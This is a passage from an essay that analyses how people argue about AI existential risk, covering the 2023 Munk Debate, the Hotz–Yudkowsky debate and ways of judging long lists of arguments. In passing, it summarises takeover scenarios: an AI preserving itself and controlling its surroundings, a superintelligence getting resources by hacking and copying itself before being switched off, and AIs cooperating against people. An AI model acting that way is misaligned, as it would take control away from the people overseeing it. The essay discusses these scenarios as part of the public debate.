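Hanania's list meets some of the conditions for a Gish gallop. It contains many arguments, and in his subtitle he asks readers to judge them by their "totality" rather than their average quality, which comes close to recommending the tactic. But he chose views that didn't sound crazy to him, disclosed that the numbers were invented and pointed out the overlaps. He also published the list in writing, so nobody has to answer it under a time limit. The list isn't a Gish gallop, but reading its eight objections aloud in a timed debate would come close to being one.

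### Answering only the weakest point

Mehdi Hasan suggests responding to a gallop by answering only its silliest item. This tests how careful the speaker was, which is fair when the audience is relying on that care. Listeners who can't check thirty claims assume the speaker checked them, and one absurd claim is good evidence that the speaker didn't.

Refuting the weakest item on a serious list gives much less reason to doubt the rest. A critic who looks for three bad items on a list of 43 will find them even if the other 40 are sound. Readers can also examine the rest for themselves. If the weak item was one of several reasons, refuting it hardly weakens the conclusion, as in the fall from 65% to 61%.

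Choosing items at random is fairer and takes little work. Suppose, for illustration, that 21 of the 43 items in *AGI Ruin* were faulty. Three items picked at random would all be faulty 11% of the time (21/43 × 20/42 × 19/41), and five would all be faulty 2% of the time. If 39 of the 43 were faulty, three random picks would all be faulty 74% of the time. A critic who picks three items at random and finds them all faulty therefore has evidence that most of the list is bad, and two more faulty items would make that evidence strong. Checking the first few references, as Bensinger wanted Jiro to do, is nearly as good if their order has nothing to do with their quality. The items in *AGI Ruin* are grouped by subject, so random choice is better there.

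The hard part is agreeing on which items are faulty. *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* calls item 8 of Yudkowsky's list wrong. That item claims that the best methods for solving the problems people want solved will readily carry over to problems they don't want solved. The objection is that companies spend billions on training for particular skills, and those skills improve much faster than the rest. A commenter answered that models trained to do software engineering also get better at legal work, and the long argument that followed ended without agreement.

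Checking a random sample also measures only how careful the author was. Five items drawn at random from the 43 would miss item 3 about 88% of the time, so the check would probably not test the step Yudkowsky relies on most. To find out whether the conclusion is true, a reader has to identify the necessary steps and try to refute those.

An author can make a list of arguments easier to assess. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, from the research group AI Impacts, sets out each argument in a few lines of premises and prints selected counterarguments directly underneath, 20 in all. One argument is that humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so an AI "species" with greater abilities would dominate humans. One reply is that elephants are much cleverer than beetles and have not obviously dominated them. According to a footnote, the arguments often don't point to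 independent scenarios or use independent evidence, so readers shouldn't combine them as if they were independent. One reader still thought that at least half of the arguments were "extremely poorly defined", and wanted to know how the countermeasures for each would differ.

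## The complaint about sceptics in public debates

Advocates, for their part, complain that sceptics win public debates with quick dismissals. A detailed version of this complaint followed the Munk Debate on AI, held in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, spoke for it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it.

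Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and a brief rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, and then closing statements. Both sides had equal time, and neither had to listen to a 45-minute speech, as Scott's biologists did.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the advocates' motion, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. Afterwards, 64% still supported it. The organisers' page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records a three-point swing and a win for the sceptics.

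The second vote is poor evidence. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked for votes by email, and nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied. The first figure to appear was 61%, which the organisers later corrected to 64%. Even an accurate count would be weak evidence, because random switching would also produce a small swing against the majority. If a tenth of each side had changed their minds, support would have fallen from 67% to 63.6%, because the larger side had more people to lose.

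### What the advocates objected to

Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, tried to explain the result, which then stood at 61%. He calls himself "heavily biased" in favour of the advocates. In his view, Bengio and Tegmark relied on years of research that newcomers find hard to follow, while LeCun and Mitchell used rules of thumb that almost everyone knows, such as the idea that people have always been afraid of technology. He also thought Mitchell was dismissive when she called the other side's worries ungrounded speculation.

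The complaint is about the effort it takes to refute the sceptics' arguments. LeCun and Mitchell made only a handful of them, and their opponents had as long to speak as they did. Neither von Wendt nor his commenters called this a Gish gallop, and nobody else seems to have done so.

The sceptics also disagreed with each other, which gave the advocates more to answer. LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive within 20 years and that engineers would make it safe. Mitchell thought human-level AI was too distant to worry about. Evidence that AI was advancing quickly would answer Mitchell's argument but not LeCun's. *Munk Debate on AI*, a post from October 2025, expresses regret that the second sceptic was not someone who shared LeCun's view and could argue for it in detail.

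Some of von Wendt's readers thought the sceptics had argued better. One said they had made the best points, including that AI will probably help with other existential risks, and accused Tegmark of appealing to authority and reversing the burden of proof. This reader still moved towards Bengio's position, mostly because the sceptics' points were already familiar. A sceptic on another forum said Tegmark had used a rule of thumb of his own when he described weapons growing deadlier, from sticks to guns to bombs. That sceptic thought none of the speakers had discussed the research on AI's abilities in enough depth to settle the question, because doing so would have been too technical for the audience.

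The advocates also missed chances to reply briefly. One reader noted that when Mitchell said a superintelligent AI would not misinterpret people's goals, the advocates could have answered that it might understand those goals and not care about them.

### "People have always been afraid of technology"

The fuller argument behind this dismissal is that people have long overestimated new dangers and dealt with the real ones. The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, published interviews with all four speakers. In his, LeCun called AI safety "just another engineering problem" and said that asking how to make human-level AI safe before anyone has designed it is like asking for safe turbojets in 1930.

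Mitchell argued that reports exaggerate what AI can do. Her example was a newspaper story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. She looked into the story and found that a person had suggested using such a worker and had typed everything in. She also argued that modern societies have many layers of institutions and technology that protect them against sudden shocks.

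One reader of von Wendt's post proposed a quick reply, asking whether nuclear weapons in the 1930s were a science-fiction risk too. The comparison shows that a fear can sound like fiction and still be justified, but to justify the fear of AI, an advocate still has to explain how AI differs from earlier technology. Bengio said in his interview that earlier tools could not think for themselves, whereas an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to preserve itself and control its surroundings. Tegmark added that some dangers stayed small because people took them seriously. Biologists pushed for a ban on biological weapons, and governments began to regulate medicines after some had killed people.

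Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sides with the advocates, went through what it would take to change Mitchell's mind. In Byrnes's *Munk AI debate* (2023), he lists four propositions:

1. Nobody should be 99% sure that a given advance in AI is more than 30 years away.
2. Thirty years is still within the foreseeable future.
3. An AI can know what people consider right without being motivated by it.
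4. A threat can be real even if nobody has a tested mathematical model of it.

To illustrate the last proposition, he imagines astronomers watching a fleet of alien spaceships approach the Earth. Nobody could calculate the chance that the aliens would wipe people out, but it would be silly to call that chance negligible. The example is vivid and takes under a minute to tell, but persuading a doubtful listener of all four propositions would take far longer than a brief rebuttal.

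The burden of proof partly offsets this. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that advocates need only show, say, a 5% chance of AGI within 20 years to make the problem urgent, while a sceptic who relies on AGI being far off must show that the chance is close to zero. Mitchell's position was easy to state but a very strong claim about a technology that had just surprised many of its developers.

### "Talk of extinction distracts from present harms"

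Mitchell made this argument in both her opening and closing statements. The harms she meant include misinformation and bias. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues set out the reasoning in full in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). They had to assemble it from interviews and opinion pieces because sceptics have published little academic work on the subject. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, so the group is not neutral.

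In their version, talk of extinction attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. They argue that these effects draw attention away from the harm AI is doing now.

Swoboda and colleagues ask three questions about each effect: whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. A full answer to Mitchell's one sentence therefore has twelve parts. They accept, for example, that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. They also note that California's governor signed bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about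 catastrophic risks. They conclude that the argument lacks evidence, but grant that there may be some trade-offs, since removing biased material from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent extinction.

Byrnes's much shorter answer is that the argument assumes the motion is false. If AI has more than a 10% chance of causing extinction within 50 years, as he believes, the danger deserves attention even if it distracts from other serious problems. If the chance is tiny, that alone is a reason to ignore it. His answer is enough in a debate on the motion, because a threat can be both real and distracting.

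It may not satisfy the audience, though. One of von Wendt's readers imagined a critic protesting that AI is already killing people and an advocate replying that it might kill everyone, and thought the reply would sound dismissive. Bengio answers more carefully in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He says that nobody asks campaigners to stop talking about climate change for fear of harming the discussion of child labour, and that people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones should be allies because both want governments to regulate AI. His answer runs to about 400 words, which would take nearly three minutes to read aloud, or half of an opening statement at the Munk Debate. It addresses only one of the 13 objections he answers in the essay.

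Byrnes also objects that by this logic everything distracts from everything else, so climate change would be a distraction from obesity. This objection is less convincing. A reader replied that priorities do matter, citing the example of a government that spends billions to rescue one man from Mars while neglecting cheaper ways to help people. The distraction argument deserves an answer in a discussion of how to divide money and attention, but the Munk motion was only about whether the threat exists.

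Byrnes complains that all four speakers, not just Mitchell, strayed from the motion, as did the moderator. They kept turning to how soon advanced AI would arrive and what governments should do about it. He points out that a meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123 would be an existential threat even though it was a century away. He was particularly annoyed with Bengio, who argued the side Byrnes agreed with, for nearly conceding that the worry depends on AGI arriving within 20 years.

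### "Nobody would build unsafe AI"

LeCun told The Hub that if people can't make advanced AI safe, "we're just not going to build it". He argues that engineers will start with systems much less intelligent than people, test them in isolation and improve them gradually, so nobody will switch on a machine one day and find that it is superintelligent. He sees no reason for such machines to want power, since that desire comes from evolution and even orangutans lack it. He also said that nobody wants to buy a dangerous machine, and that people in the 1950s gave up on nuclear-powered cars and rockets as too dangerous.

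Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument, because people would have several chances to avert the danger. They could decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, deny it access to weapons or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think the later chances would help little, since a system far cleverer than people could get resources by hacking and copy itself before anyone switched it off. The first chance is better, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system before they finished building it and then agree not to go ahead. They add that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

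The quickest reply is that companies often act irresponsibly. David Krueger, an AI researcher who commented on von Wendt's post, gave an economic reason to expect the same of AI companies. Safety from extinction benefits everyone, but the company that provides it bears the cost, so companies will provide too little of it. Bengio's essay cites fossil fuels and thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects, as cases in which profit conflicted with public safety. Nuclear-powered cars are a weaker precedent because much of the danger would have been to their buyers.

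A well-meaning company might also fail. LeCun said he had a design for controllable AI, but that nobody had built it and "we don't know if it works". Byrnes thinks the design would produce an AI that pursues its own interests with no regard for people. He adds that LeCun and the advocates were partly describing the same situation from different positions. Fires rarely spread through cities because fire departments treat them as a serious problem, but an outsider who sees how rarely they spread may think the problem is minor. Similarly, if AI turns out safe because engineers work hard on its safety, LeCun's prediction will have come true, but the advocates will also have been right that there was a danger to work on.

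In the interview, LeCun also bet that autoregressive language models, which write text one piece at a time, would disappear within five years because something more controllable and better at reasoning and planning would replace them. The five years end in June 2028. As of December 2026, such models still lead the field, and companies have improved their reasoning by training them further instead of replacing them. LeCun looks unlikely to win the bet.

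The forecast was still reasonable in 2023. Bengio told the same interviewer that the models of the day lacked deliberate reasoning, and Byrnes agreed with Mitchell that language models were a dead end on the way to human-level AI. LeCun also said that if scaling up these models produced human-level intelligence, which he doubted, they would be "intrinsically unsafe", and he expected people to abandon them. Companies have kept making them more powerful, which weakens his assurance that people would stop, though it doesn't prove that the models are unsafe.

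### Hotz against Yudkowsky

In August 2023 the programmer George Hotz debated Yudkowsky on YouTube for 90 minutes, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as moderator. The two could interrupt and question each other, as Scott had wanted to do with Gish, but they still did not stay on one subject. A blogger who took notes, and mostly sided with Yudkowsky, wrote that Hotz chose the topics while Yudkowsky defended a fixed position, and that the debate wandered through 10 to 20 metaphors and talking points. Hotz usually moved on once Yudkowsky had answered, sometimes when he could have pressed him on a weak answer. This resembles switching, though moving on from a weak answer did little to help Hotz's case.

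The same blogger thought Hotz was treating Yudkowsky's case as one that would fail if he refuted any step. Hotz pressed him on whether an AI could build "diamond nanobots", microscopic machines that might kill everyone. Yudkowsky said that his argument didn't need them but that a superintelligence would of course use them, which gave Hotz a reason to keep asking. A reader of the notes complained that sceptics demand to know exactly what a superintelligence would do and then treat any implausible-sounding detail as proof that AI is safe. The reader compared this to explaining general relativity to an audience that has never heard of it while an opponent keeps interrupting to disagree.

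Another reader defended Hotz's approach, arguing that the dispute has three positions: AI is safe, AI causes problems that people can contain, or AI kills nearly everyone. This reader said the third requires an AI that has goals, keeps them stable, improves itself rapidly and has the means to kill, so disproving any one of these refutes the third position but not the second. The first reader answered that neither stable goals nor rapid self-improvement is necessary. If that is right, Hotz could have won both points without showing that extinction is much less likely.

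Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, blames both men. He wanted them to find a disagreement, state their positions, hear a rebuttal and decide whether they had settled it before moving to the next. Instead, he says, they stated their positions in "39 different versions" and settled nothing. Miessler thought Hotz lost because his argument was hard to make out, and he found Yudkowsky's case frightening. But he raised an objection to Yudkowsky's case that he was surprised not to hear more often. He argued that an AI would also find it hard to do anything difficult on the first try, so its early failures might warn people.

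The debate did produce one clear disagreement. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hotz was pleased that he and Yudkowsky had found a question with a factual answer: whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In this puzzle, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Yudkowsky thinks such AIs could find a way to trust each other, which would let them unite against people. Hotz is 99% sure that they couldn't in practice, and expects them to fight among themselves. The two men had touched on the subject earlier, but Hotz called it the crux of the debate only after about 84 minutes, five minutes before the closing summaries.
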